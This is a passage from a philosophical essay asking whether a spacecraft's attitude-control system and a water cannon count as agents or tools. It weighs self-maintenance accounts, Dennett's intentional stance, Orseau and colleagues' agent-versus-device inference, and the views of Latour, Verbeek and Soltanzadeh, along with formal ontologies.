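Babcock and McShea's account also implies that a beetle has more agency with its eyes covered, because nothing outside is directing it, even though it wanders aimlessly. They accept this and say that more agency is not always better. By the same reasoning, a satellite would gain agency if it lost sight of the stars, whereas Franklin and Graesser's reasoning implied that it might stop being an agent. Freedom from outside guidance seems different from the ability to act, since an animal that cannot tell where it is going can do less than one that can.

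### Goals that evolution supplied

The main objection to requiring a goal of one's own is that organisms did not choose their goals either. A bacterium swims towards sugar because bacteria that did so in the past left more descendants. Its goal came from natural selection, just as the spacecraft's came from engineers. If a goal that comes from elsewhere cannot be one's own, then neither the bacterium nor the spacecraft has a goal of its own. Natural selection is not a person, but this does little to answer the objection, because the fact that nobody gave an organism its goal does not make the goal its own.

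Defenders reply that the view is about how a system maintains itself now, not where its goals came from. Evolution explains how the bacterium came to seek sugar, but sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, likewise say that such accounts base norms on a system's present self-maintenance, not on conscious design.

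We can test the reply by changing the history. Suppose chemists assembled Barandiaran's protocell in a laboratory. It would have designers and no ancestors, but there would still be a right rate for food to enter. Now suppose a working satellite came together by a freak accident. Nobody would have given it a target, and it would not need to keep to one to hold itself together. On this view, whether something has its own goals does not depend on whether it had a designer. Räz's view, by contrast, makes a controller's history decisive.

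The reply works well for feeding but less well for some other behaviour. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die after they spawn. Evolution explains both behaviours, since stinging protects the bee's relatives and spawning produces offspring, but neither helps the animal maintain itself. If an animal's goals are its own only when they serve its self-maintenance, the bee has no goal of its own in stinging, although stinging is surely something it does.

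One answer is that the relevant self may be larger than the individual. Babcock and McShea suggest that for many behaviours the ant colony may be the agent and the ant mainly a part of it. The same could be true of bees, but salmon do not live in colonies. Barandiaran and colleagues answer more generally that self-maintenance need not mean biological survival. Habits and patterns of nervous activity can also sustain themselves and set their own norms. This also accounts for human commitments, as in Yin and Wu's example of someone who goes hungry to keep a promise. But it weakens the link with staying alive, and it raises the question of why a machine could not have self-sustaining habits too.

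### Whether an artefact could qualify

People who base agency on self-maintenance disagree about machines. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) take a strict view in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, holding that there is no life without agency. They define agency as the activity by which an organism maintains its life functions and operates in its environment, so they include plant growth and the chemistry inside a cell. They also reject comparisons between organisms and machines, including computers. A spacecraft has no life functions, so their definition excludes it. But the claim that every living thing is an agent does not rule out non-living agents.

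Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary. They think robots might qualify by maintaining their own patterns of behaviour, as animals maintain habits. Barandiaran sounds more cautious in his later article, where he says that machines are not a good place to start in explaining agency because they need people for their design and continued existence. This dependence is a reason to begin with cells, but it doesn't show that machines can't be agents, because many organisms depend on others too. A tapeworm needs a host, and a baby needs someone to care for it. Unlike a spacecraft, though, they rebuild themselves when given food and shelter.

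Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and considers whether systems of people and machines could meet them. A space mission might meet them. Its staff replace equipment on the ground, send new software to the craft and train their successors, so the mission does much to maintain itself. If the mission were an agent, attitude control would be more like one of its organs than an agent in its own right.

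Formosa and colleagues contrast current AI systems with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts itself to stay alive. But they leave open the possibility that future artificial systems will have basic agency, and they do not think this would require consciousness.

Yin and Wu give more specific conditions that a machine would have to meet before anything could matter to it, at least in a functional sense. It would need a variable that helps keep the system organised, constrains what it does in several areas, leaves it vulnerable when something disturbs the variable, and remains open to change through the system's own history. It isn't enough for a programmer to label a variable "energy" or "pain".

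The charge in a spacecraft's battery meets most of these requirements. It keeps the computer running, a low charge can affect both where the craft points and which instruments stay on, and the craft fails without it. It falls short on history if engineers have fixed the charge level at which the craft reacts, so that past shortages make no difference. But they could write software that raised this level each time the battery nearly ran out. A spacecraft with that software would arguably meet all four requirements. Those who insist on self-construction would still deny that it has goals of its own, because it could not make any of the parts it depends on.

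## Agency as a matter of how a system is described

The criteria so far treat agency as a fact about the system itself. Some philosophers and computer scientists think agency also depends on how someone describes the system. One can describe a spacecraft's controller as a circuit that turns sensor readings into torques, or as something that wants to face the Earth. On this view, whether the controller counts as an agent depends on which description works better.

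### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea for beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways that someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the electric currents through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. She could take the design stance and work out from the program what its designers meant it to do in this position, assuming that every part does its job. Or she could take the intentional stance, assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and work out what the best move would be. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance gave a human opponent the best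 chance of winning.

Design-stance predictions fail when a part breaks. Intentional-stance predictions fail then too, and also when the design is poor, because a badly programmed computer may not choose the best move. People can switch between stances. Dennett says that the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance.

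Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behaviour. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do whatever serves those desires if those beliefs are true. Dennett also makes the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs. He is writing about belief, but on the standard conception of agency, something that acts on its beliefs and desires is an agent, so his test for believers is also a test for agents.

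The test needs a limit, because we can describe anything as a rational agent. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. So a thing counts as an agent only if it offers predictive gain, meaning that treating it as having beliefs and desires helps us predict what we otherwise could not, or could not as easily. A water cannon lying beside a pool offers no more predictive gain than the lectern.

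### The thermostat as the borderline case

Describing a thermostat as having beliefs helps a little in predicting what it will do. Someone who knows nothing about switches can predict that it will turn the boiler off when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett regards this as a handy crutch for people who aren't mechanically minded, and says engineers can understand the device without it.

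*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain an intentional stance. The paper explains that the thermostat is a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple: it starts heating whenever the temperature falls below the setting, or it tries to keep the temperature close to the setting. A falling stone is not borderline, because saying that it wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. Its policy network, which picks moves, only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of the network would be a vast list of numbers, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win.

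Dennett also thinks that a thermostat's beliefs have hardly any content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. He imagines gradually giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, so there is more reason to say that its internal states are about heat.

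Attitude control ranks slightly above the thermostat on this scale. The one-axis control rule would work for any angle, so it could hold a ship on course. The complete system is harder to repurpose, because its star tracker and star map would be useless for regulating a boiler.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use a calculation to choose between descriptions. They compare formal versions of the physical and intentional stances, leaving out the design stance. An observer records a system's inputs, x, and outputs, y, and considers two families of hypotheses.

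In the device family, each hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of every possible output, given what has happened so far. In the agent family, each hypothesis consists of a goal and a model of the environment, which together determine which outputs would serve the goal best. Real agents make mistakes, so under each agent hypothesis the system produces one of the best outputs with probability 1 − ε and some other output with probability ε.

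The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so she averages over each family. For devices, the average is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that a particular device would produce the outputs she saw, given the inputs. The weight w_d is how likely she thought that device was before she saw anything, compared with other devices. M_g is the corresponding average over goals. If she starts with even odds between the two families, Bayes' rule gives

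P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) ÷ [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

For example, if the observed behaviour had an average probability of 0.03 under the goals and 0.01 under the devices, the probability that the system is an agent would be 0.75.

The weights are the observer's prior over descriptions. Orseau and colleagues discuss the option of giving an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Simpler descriptions then start with more weight, but enough evidence can outweigh this advantage. They add that one could also choose weights to suit a particular observer's background knowledge and computing power.

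The two families overlap, because anything that pursues a goal is also a device. A device's program could contain the goal and instructions for calculating the best action, so the device description need only be longer than the agent description by the length of those instructions. The gap can grow if the observer also penalises descriptions that take a long time to run. Calculating the best action adds no penalty to an agent description, so the penalty on devices could become so large that everything looked like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

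### What the experiments found

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 situations and more than 100 trillion fixed rules for responding to them. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenter chose the triangle's path and used the program to evaluate it.

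When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the program calculated odds of more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. It also classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls. A rule for turning when there is a wall ahead explains that path more simply than a desire to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one in favour of an agent. The program still classified the triangle as an agent when it took a meandering route of 66 steps to the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

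Two other results show how much the classification depends on the hypotheses the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The program classified it as an agent if the agent family allowed changes of goal, but a device explained the path better if every agent had to keep the same goal. In the other run, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. Both families fit the path poorly, but the program still gave the device family a probability of 0.92 because it had no third option.

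### The method applied to the spacecraft and the water cannon

For the one-axis controller, both descriptions are short. As a device, it applies a torque that opposes the angle, with a gain of 1, and the rate of turning, with a gain of 14. As an agent, it tries to keep the angle small without using much torque. We can state this goal exactly as making the following total as small as possible:

∫ (angle² + torque²) dt

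This adds up the squared angle and the squared torque over time, in radians and newton metres. For a satellite with an inertia of 100 kg m², standard control theory gives 1 and √200, or about 14.1, as the best gains for this goal. The two descriptions therefore predict almost the same behaviour, and an observer would need very precise measurements to tell them apart. Without them, her verdict would depend mostly on her weights. She would favour an agent by about a thousand to one if the goal took ten fewer bits to write down than the rule, and a device by as much if it took ten more. The number of bits depends on the language she uses, so a different language could change her verdict about the same spacecraft.

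Other evidence could separate the descriptions. Suppose the satellite docks with another craft and its inertia doubles. The best gain for the rate is now √400, or 20, but the controller still uses 14. The device description predicts this, but the agent description does so only if the observer adds that the satellite falsely believes its inertia is still 100. Dennett allows false beliefs but thinks each one needs a special story about how it arose. Here the story is that engineers supplied the old figure, but adding it makes the agent description longer.

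The water cannon's inputs are the direction the woman points it and her push on the handle. Given these, a device description predicts the jet almost perfectly. A description on which the cannon wants to soak her friend does worse, because it predicts that the water will go towards the friend even when the woman is aiming at a tree. If an observer recorded only where the water landed, and the jet followed the friend around the pool, the agent description would predict much better than the device description, but it would be a description of the woman and the cannon together.

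### Levels of abstraction

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) also makes agency depend on description, but it doesn't use beliefs or desires. It judges a system at a chosen "level of abstraction", a selection of features to observe. At that level, an agent must respond to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

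They want to show that something can do good or evil without being responsible for it. On their account, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on the features under observation, and it does not need free will or mental states. Johnson denies that computers can be moral agents.

Suppose an operator observes only her own commands to a spacecraft and the direction of its antenna. At this level of description, the attitude controller is interactive because the craft turns when she sends a new target. It is also autonomous because it corrects the antenna's drift without a command from her. An engineer who also observes the sensor readings sees every torque as a response to a reading, so at that level the controller's autonomy is doubtful. The controller's rule never changes, so it isn't adaptable at either level and is therefore not an agent.

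A self-tuning controller is a stronger candidate for agency. Suppose it measures how fast the satellite turns for a given torque, uses this to estimate the inertia, and recalculates its gains. After the docking, it would raise the second gain from 14 to 20. At the operator's level it has changed the rule by which it responds, so it meets all three conditions for agency. But the engineer could treat the estimated inertia as part of the system's state. One fixed rule would then cover both the corrections and the tuning, so at that level the controller would not be adaptable and therefore would not be an agent.

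Floridi and Sanders accept that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. If we observed a learning animal in enough detail, we could probably describe it by fixed laws too. So if we treated the engineer's level as the correct one because it leaves less out, we would have to conclude that nothing is an agent.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers. It asks whether an artificial agent that changed its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. The self-tuning controller is far from having that autonomy, since its designers decided exactly how it would tune itself.

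The water cannon is at most interactive, since it does nothing without a stimulus and responds to a push the same way every time.

### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. They use the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues but split normativity in two, so that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt to pursue it. They call the choices that determine whether a system has these properties a reference frame, and argue that each of the four depends on one.

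In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw a system's boundary around the attitude-control computer, the whole spacecraft, or the spacecraft and its operators.

A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, researchers can build a model of what causes what, but Abel and colleagues point out that the answer then depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of the spacecraft included only the operators' commands and the antenna's direction, the operators would seem to be the only source of its movements. Adding sunlight and the wheels' torque would show that much of the movement comes from a controller responding to things nobody had commanded.

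Goals are difficult to attribute because every behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A related problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. A goal that gives every outcome zero reward is consistent with anything the system does, because no action is worse than any other. An observer therefore needs a further principle to pick out meaningful goals, such as preferring simple ones or asking, as Dennett does, whether a goal helps to explain the behaviour.

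Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. In another sense it doesn't, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically, and they say it is unclear how to choose between frames. They call the choice arbitrary, but their examples mostly show that we have to make one, which doesn't mean that every choice is equally good. Some of their claims are also narrower than their conclusion. For instance, they say only that the source of an action depends on the frame in some cases, which leaves open whether it always does.

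The comparison with physics gives some reason for caution. A spacecraft's speed depends on what we measure it against, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another. No comparable rules exist for judgements about agency. Some aspects of motion also do not depend on the frame in this way, since a gyroscope measures rotation without any outside reference.

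One could also find a frame in which the water cannon is an agent. In that frame, any change in output would count as adapting, any regular effect would count as a goal, and something could be the source of a movement that somebody else pushed it into. The wall that the wrecking ball knocks down would then be an agent too. To say what is wrong with this frame, we need a principle for choosing between frames. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate, which leads back to Dennett.

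### What the observer knows

Predictive gain seems to depend on the observer. If treating a machine as an agent helps only people who don't understand it, then giving them the manual would turn it from an agent into a tool. This is close to Holtgrave's claim that ignorance makes machines look like agents. In 1971, Dennett accepted that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later, he rejected the idea that something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

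Dennett considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour from physics alone. To them, people would be like thermostats. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares and still miss something real. Unless they saw that many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that we describe using beliefs and desires.

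Similarly, the spacecraft's antenna ends up facing the Earth whatever pushes the craft, and whether it uses wheels or thrusters. An engineer who calculated each torque separately would miss this pattern, but she can describe it without mentioning beliefs or desires. She can say that the system's designers built it to hold whatever attitude is in its memory, just as someone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without assuming that it wants anything.

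This design-stance description is the main rival to treating attitude control as an agent, and Orseau and colleagues leave it out. Once we include it, the intentional stance adds almost nothing to our predictions. Dennett's reply doesn't remove this difficulty, because predictive gain depends on how much better the intentional stance works than the available alternatives, and those depend on what people know. This is so even if it is an objective fact that the intentional stance works for the spacecraft.

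The gain is larger for more complicated machines. Dennett remarks that even the cleverest engineers may find it practically impossible to think clearly about a remote-controlled space probe without viewing it as trying, wanting and believing. For example, an operator who wants to know which of several routes a Mars rover will choose might do better to ask which looks safest than to work through the rover's program.

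### Prediction and causes

Another objection is that a goal may predict behaviour well without helping to cause it. Dennett describes an electrician who protected his water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best. This reasoning worked, at least a little, though lightning has no goals. The grid experiments have a similar weakness. The program classified the triangle as an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon, but the experimenter had chosen the path, so any goal of reaching the balloon was the experimenter's.

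The same could happen with a satellite under remote control. If its operators copied the automatic corrections skilfully enough, an observer who saw only the satellite's movements would give it the same probability of being an agent as if its own computer were controlling it.

Orseau and colleagues could answer that the observer has left out an input. If she included the radio signals, she would find that they control the thrusters, just as the woman's hand controls the jet. This answer works, but to choose the right inputs the observer has to know something about what causes the behaviour, and comparing the descriptions doesn't tell her this.

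Dennett's own answer is that the sustained success of the intentional stance is good evidence of a system's internal organisation. The stance works for people in such a wide range of situations that only a system with a complicated and suitable internal organisation could sustain that success. This argument is much less convincing for attitude control, since a door with a spring and a shock absorber moves according to the same equation.

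Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite cases that no single mechanism covers. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A simple reaction explains this behaviour, so we have no reason to say that the creature thinks it will get food. An animal that gets food in many different ways, after many different sights and smells, meets the condition, because what its movements have in common is that they are likely to bring it food. Bennett thinks thermostats fail the condition, which would explain why it seems wrong to say that they want anything.

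The one-axis controller fails too, because one rule linking readings to torques covers everything it does. A more elaborate spacecraft might do slightly better. It might find its attitude from the stars, or from the Sun and a radio beacon if the star tracker failed, and turn itself with wheels, thrusters or magnets. The more such methods it had, the less its corrections would have in common except that they pointed the antenna at the Earth. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree and says it has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. A critic could still reply that engineers had written a separate rule for each method, and that the list of rules would explain the spacecraft's behaviour just as well as a desire to face the Earth would.

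## Agency as making a difference to what happens

Some philosophers and sociologists think that anything that makes a difference to what happens is an agent, even if it has no beliefs, feedback loop or goals of its own. A spacecraft's corrections make such a difference because they keep the antenna on target so that the data arrive. They have this effect whether an engineer explains them by a list of rules or by attributing to the spacecraft a desire to face the Earth.

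The French sociologist Bruno Latour holds a well-known version of this view. He defines agents as things that "make some difference to the state of affairs" (quoted in Soltanzadeh, 2024, *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*). He counts objects as agents because they often do the same work as people. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes his example of a street where cars should not exceed 30 miles an hour. A police officer can wave drivers down, a sign can display an instruction to slow down, or a speed bump can force them to. Latour says the officer and the speed bump carry the same "program of action", and he calls anything that carries such a program an agent or "actant".

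According to Latour, people do not act alone either. When a driver puts on her seat belt, the warning light, the engineers who fitted it and the police who check on drivers all help bring this about. Saying that she did it only emphasises one member of the network.

An attitude-control system also has a program of action, which is to turn the antenna back if it drifts too far from the Earth. The water cannon has a simpler one, which is to send out a jet of water if someone pushes the handle. Both therefore count as agents. Johnson and Noorman recognise a similar causal sense of the word but reserve a more demanding kind of agency for people, a distinction that Latour refuses to make in advance.

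### Agency that people and things share

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that agency belongs to people and technologies together. His main example, in his chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, is the ultrasound scan. Whether a child was born with certain congenital diseases used to be a matter of fate. Now that parents can find out during pregnancy, it has become a matter of choice, and even refusing the scan is a decision. Ultrasound also changed how people think about abortion, although nobody developed it for that purpose. Verbeek concludes that the parents and the scan each contribute to the decision, and that this kind of agency could not exist without both. Unlike Latour, who treats people and things as equals, Verbeek says they are distinct but not separate.

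On Verbeek's view, neither a water cannon nor a spacecraft is an agent by itself, but both contribute to agency that would not exist without them. A woman holding a water cannon may see a friend on the far side of the pool as a target, which she would have no reason to do if her hands were empty. So the cannon affects what she intends as well as what she can do. Spacecraft operators depend on signals from the craft to learn which way it is facing, and the pictures it sends may influence where they point it next.

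This seems to suit the cannon better than the spacecraft, because the woman and the cannon produce every shot together, whereas most of the spacecraft's corrections happen while nobody is deciding anything.

### Peterson and Spahn's objections

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstruct an argument from Verbeek's earlier writings:

1. Artefacts actively shape how people experience the world and live in it.
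2. People and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have intentionality.
4. Therefore, moral agency is spread over people and artefacts.

Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises. Verbeek supports the first with examples such as revolving doors, which keep out the wind but also people in wheelchairs. Peterson and Spahn accept that artefacts have such effects, often unforeseen ones, but they think the word "actively" is wrong, because the door is passive and the active party is the designer or inventor who decided to produce it.

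That is a fair description of the water cannon, but it is less convincing for a reaction wheel, which runs on the craft's own power. Peterson and Spahn base this description on the claim that an artefact's impact is never independent of the people who decided to make it. But as Berkich's example of the programmed android showed, having a designer does not settle whether a machine does anything.

Taken literally, the premise about separate existence is false. Peterson and Spahn point out that if all human beings suddenly died, solar-powered satellites would go on existing for decades. They also reject two other readings of the premise. The first is that a technology includes the knowledge of how to operate it, which would die with us. They reply that our knowledge of Saturn would die too, and that doesn't show that people and Saturn have no separate existence. The second is that technology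 helps to determine what counts as a person or a thing, since a scan presents the foetus to its parents as a possible patient. They answer that this shows only how people come to hold their beliefs. The Pope also influences what many people believe, and he exists separately from them.

Peterson and Spahn find the premise about intentionality the least plausible. In an example Verbeek borrows, a fountain pen is slow, which gives the writer time to think over the sentence, whereas a word processor makes it easy to go back and change a word. Verbeek infers that each has an intentionality that promotes a certain kind of use. They reply that a path through an Alpine valley also promotes a certain kind of use but has no intentions.

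In his later chapter, Verbeek answers a similar objection from Peterson about mountains, which influence climbers without intending to. He says he meant that things help to direct people's attention and shape what people intend, never that they have intentions of their own, and he notes that the Latin *intendere* means to give direction. This makes the premise much more plausible but the conclusion less surprising. Peterson and Spahn already agree that artefacts hugely influence what people do, so the remaining dispute is mainly about whether to call this influence a share in agency.

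### Soltanzadeh's account of impact

Soltanzadeh has a different objection to giving agency only to combinations of people and things, which is that each combination is part of a larger one. A soldier watching a radar screen forms a combination with the radar. The two belong to a unit with a commander and an anti-missile system, the unit belongs to an army, and the army has allies. If only the largest combination is an agent, we can say nothing useful about the soldier. Similarly, the spacecraft's computer belongs to the spacecraft, which belongs to a mission, which belongs to a space agency.

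His solution is to allow agents at every level and to count anything that has an impact as an agent. The radar is an agent because it affects what the soldier believes, the soldier and the radar together are an agent because they affect what the commander believes, and so on.

Soltanzadeh restricts which impacts count. If a small asteroid hits a planet outside the Milky Way, nothing is gained by calling it an agent, because the collision plays no part in anybody's life. For the same reason, he denies that an alien hermit on a remote planet is an agent, however intelligent. In his view, an ordinary die becomes an agent when someone rolls it to decide where to go. An ultrasound machine is an agent when a doctor relies on its images, but not when another doctor ignores the same images and makes her own diagnosis.

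So the spacecraft's controller is an agent as long as the mission matters to somebody. If everyone permanently stopped listening to the craft, the controller would no longer be an agent, even though the craft's wheels kept making the same corrections. This seems wrong if the question is whether the spacecraft can act. A hermit who builds a hut is surely doing something, even if nobody ever hears about it.

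Soltanzadeh could reply that this was not his question. He says he wants a concept that helps to explain how people and machines work together and how to regulate them, not the universal truth about agency. Regulators who require a human to supervise a machine usually assume that she will use her capacity to reason. But people who work with machines also get tired, trust the machines too much and lose their skills, so what someone is capable of may be a poor guide to the difference she makes. That is a good reason for regulators to study impact, but not for Baker or Barandiaran to change their minds, since they were asking something else.

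### Six channels

According to Soltanzadeh, an agent can have an impact through six channels. Four of them operate while people are using a system. Goal setting determines what the system is to achieve, sensation gathers information, evaluation processes that information, and action changes something in the world. Action in this sense doesn't require an intention, so a missile acts when it destroys its target. The other two channels, design and regulation, usually operate from further away. Designers affect what users can do, and regulators affect what users decide by setting rules, such as laws or a manager's instructions. The table shows how the channels apply to both devices, with invented examples of regulation.

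| Channel | Spacecraft | Water cannon and its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | The operators choose an attitude. | The operator chooses a target. |
| Sensation | The star tracker and gyroscopes take readings. | The operator watches where the water lands. |
| Evaluation | The computer compares the readings with the target and calculates a torque. | The operator judges the distance and the wind. |
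| Action | The wheels and thrusters turn the craft. | The operator aims and pumps, and the cannon turns her push into a jet. |
| Design | Engineers chose the hardware, the star map and the gains. | The makers chose the size of the tube and piston. |
| Regulation | A mission rule requires two people to check each new command. | The pool's owner forbids soaking strangers. |

Both devices are agents on this account. The spacecraft's own equipment affects what happens by sensing, evaluating and acting, while the cannon does so only by acting, and its operator contributes to that action.

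Soltanzadeh gives some channels more weight than others. Traditionally, goal setting matters most, so a commander who orders a soldier to shoot something down has more agency than the soldier or the weapon. But this ranking can change. If a doctor always follows a computer's diagnosis, the computer has more agency than she does, even though she officially makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a spacecraft's operators have a high degree of agency while they choose its attitude themselves, but would have less if they always approved whatever attitude a planning program suggested. The water cannon has much less agency than the woman holding it, since she does everything except form the jet.

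### What is left of the distinction

A criterion that counts the water cannon as an agent may be too broad. Sunlight pushes the spacecraft off target, and the operators care about that push as much as about the wheels' correction. Since Soltanzadeh says that something with any properties at all can be an agent, it is hard to see how he could exclude sunlight. If sunlight is also an agent, calling the controller an agent does not distinguish it from the disturbance it corrects.

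The natural reply is to replace the line between agents and tools with degrees of agency. We can then ask how much difference the water cannon makes, and by what means, rather than whether it is an agent. Soltanzadeh explicitly prefers this to an all-or-nothing distinction.

However, he gives no way to measure impact. One could try removing each part to see what changes. Without its controller, the satellite in the one-axis example would drift off target. But it would also drift if somebody cut the wire to its reaction wheel, so by this test the wire has as much agency as the controller. The result also depends on which outcome we choose. Without the cannon, the woman could still soak a friend next to her with a bucket, but she could not reach a friend thirty feet away.

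The channels through which an artefact has its impact separate the spacecraft from the cannon better than the amount of impact does. Suppose a mission needs its satellite to point at the Earth only to within ten degrees. Replacing the satellite's computer with a weighted boom would then make no difference to the mission. But the boom, unlike the computer, has no impact through sensation or evaluation.

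To use those channels, however, a device needs the inner capacities to sense and evaluate. Soltanzadeh accepts that capacities are relevant when they lead to an impact, and denies only that one fixed set of them defines agency. His account can therefore be used to distinguish the spacecraft from the water cannon, but in much the same way as feedback control already did.

### Where formal schemes put artefacts

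Computer scientists face a version of this question when they build an ontology, a formal classification of the things a program has to reason about. An ontology must assign artefacts to a category, and existing ontologies assign them to different ones.

In Troquard, in *A formal theory for conceptualizing artefacts and tool manipulations*, two axioms make every tool an agent:

TOL(t) → ART(t)

ART(t) → AGT(t)

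In Troquard's scheme, every tool is an artefact and every artefact is an agent, so the question "agent or tool?" has no use. Troquard still distinguishes people from artefacts by calling people natural agents, which no artefact can be.

The logic describes what an agent does with an operator, E. The formula E_x φ means that x brings it about that φ, where φ is a statement such as "the antenna faces the Earth". It leaves open how x does this, and whether x does it on purpose. The main axioms are:

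- E_x φ → φ. If an agent brings something about, it is true.
- ¬E_x ⊤. No agent brings about a tautology, such as "the antenna faces the Earth or it does not".
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then bringing about φ is equivalent to bringing about ψ.

A second operator, A, stands for trying, which may fail. When x is a person, A_x φ means that she purposely tries to bring about φ. When x is an artefact, it means that somebody has given it the function of bringing about φ. An artefact that "tries" and fails is not working properly. So a water cannon tries to produce a jet only in the sense that its makers designed it to produce one.

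Troquard represents an agent a achieving φ with the help of a tool t as follows:

[AE(a, t)]φ = E_t(A_a φ → φ) ∧ A_a φ

Let a be the woman, t the cannon and φ the statement that her friend is wet. The formula means that the cannon brings it about that, if she tries to wet him, he is wet, and that she does try. It follows that he is wet, but not that either she or the cannon brought this about. Troquard attributes the success to some cohesion between user and tool, which is close to Verbeek's idea of shared agency, although most people would say that she soaked him.

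The cannon's function has to be chosen carefully. If it were designed to make sure that anyone the woman tries to wet gets wet, the logic would classify it as faulty whenever she aimed badly and missed. A better description is that if she pushes the handle, a jet comes out.

This function depends on something the user does, whereas a spacecraft's function can simply be that its antenna faces the Earth. In Troquard's logic, a designed function also lasts until some agent changes it, while a person's aims come and go. This fits a spacecraft, which keeps its target while its operators sleep. Both devices are agents in this logic, but the difference between them can still be expressed. However, Troquard assumes as an axiom that they are agents, so the logic gives no independent reason to call them agents.

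By contrast, Umbrico (2019) classifies industrial robots as non-agentive. *Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on planning software, extends DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology that divides physical objects into agentive and non-agentive ones. It puts robots under artefacts, a subcategory of the non-agentive objects, because they lack intentional states and most of them merely respond to stimuli in fixed ways. Umbrico distinguishes robots from other artefacts because people expect them to "behave agent-like". On this account they mimic agents without being agents, though Umbrico leaves open that future robots might be full agents. For convenience, the thesis still calls robots agents after classifying them this way.

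An attitude-control system would probably count as one of these mimics, since the behaviour can be as simple as responding to a stimulus. A water cannon would not, because nobody expects it to behave like an agent. Umbrico's scheme therefore draws roughly the same line as Troquard's logic, but among non-agents instead of agents. A third scheme, OpenCyc, has separate classes for agentive and non-agentive artefacts, so its users could put the attitude-control system in one and the cannon in the other.

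### Moral factors

Brey thinks the choice of label matters. He judges a concept by whether it highlights something important without hiding something else important. Calling artefacts moral agents highlights how much they affect people's behaviour, which moral philosophers have tended to overlook, but it hides the fact that people act for reasons. We can say that a car slowed down because speed bumps are for slowing cars, or because traffic planners wanted it to slow down, but not because the speed bump intended it to. We can also argue with a person about what she ought to do, whereas we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

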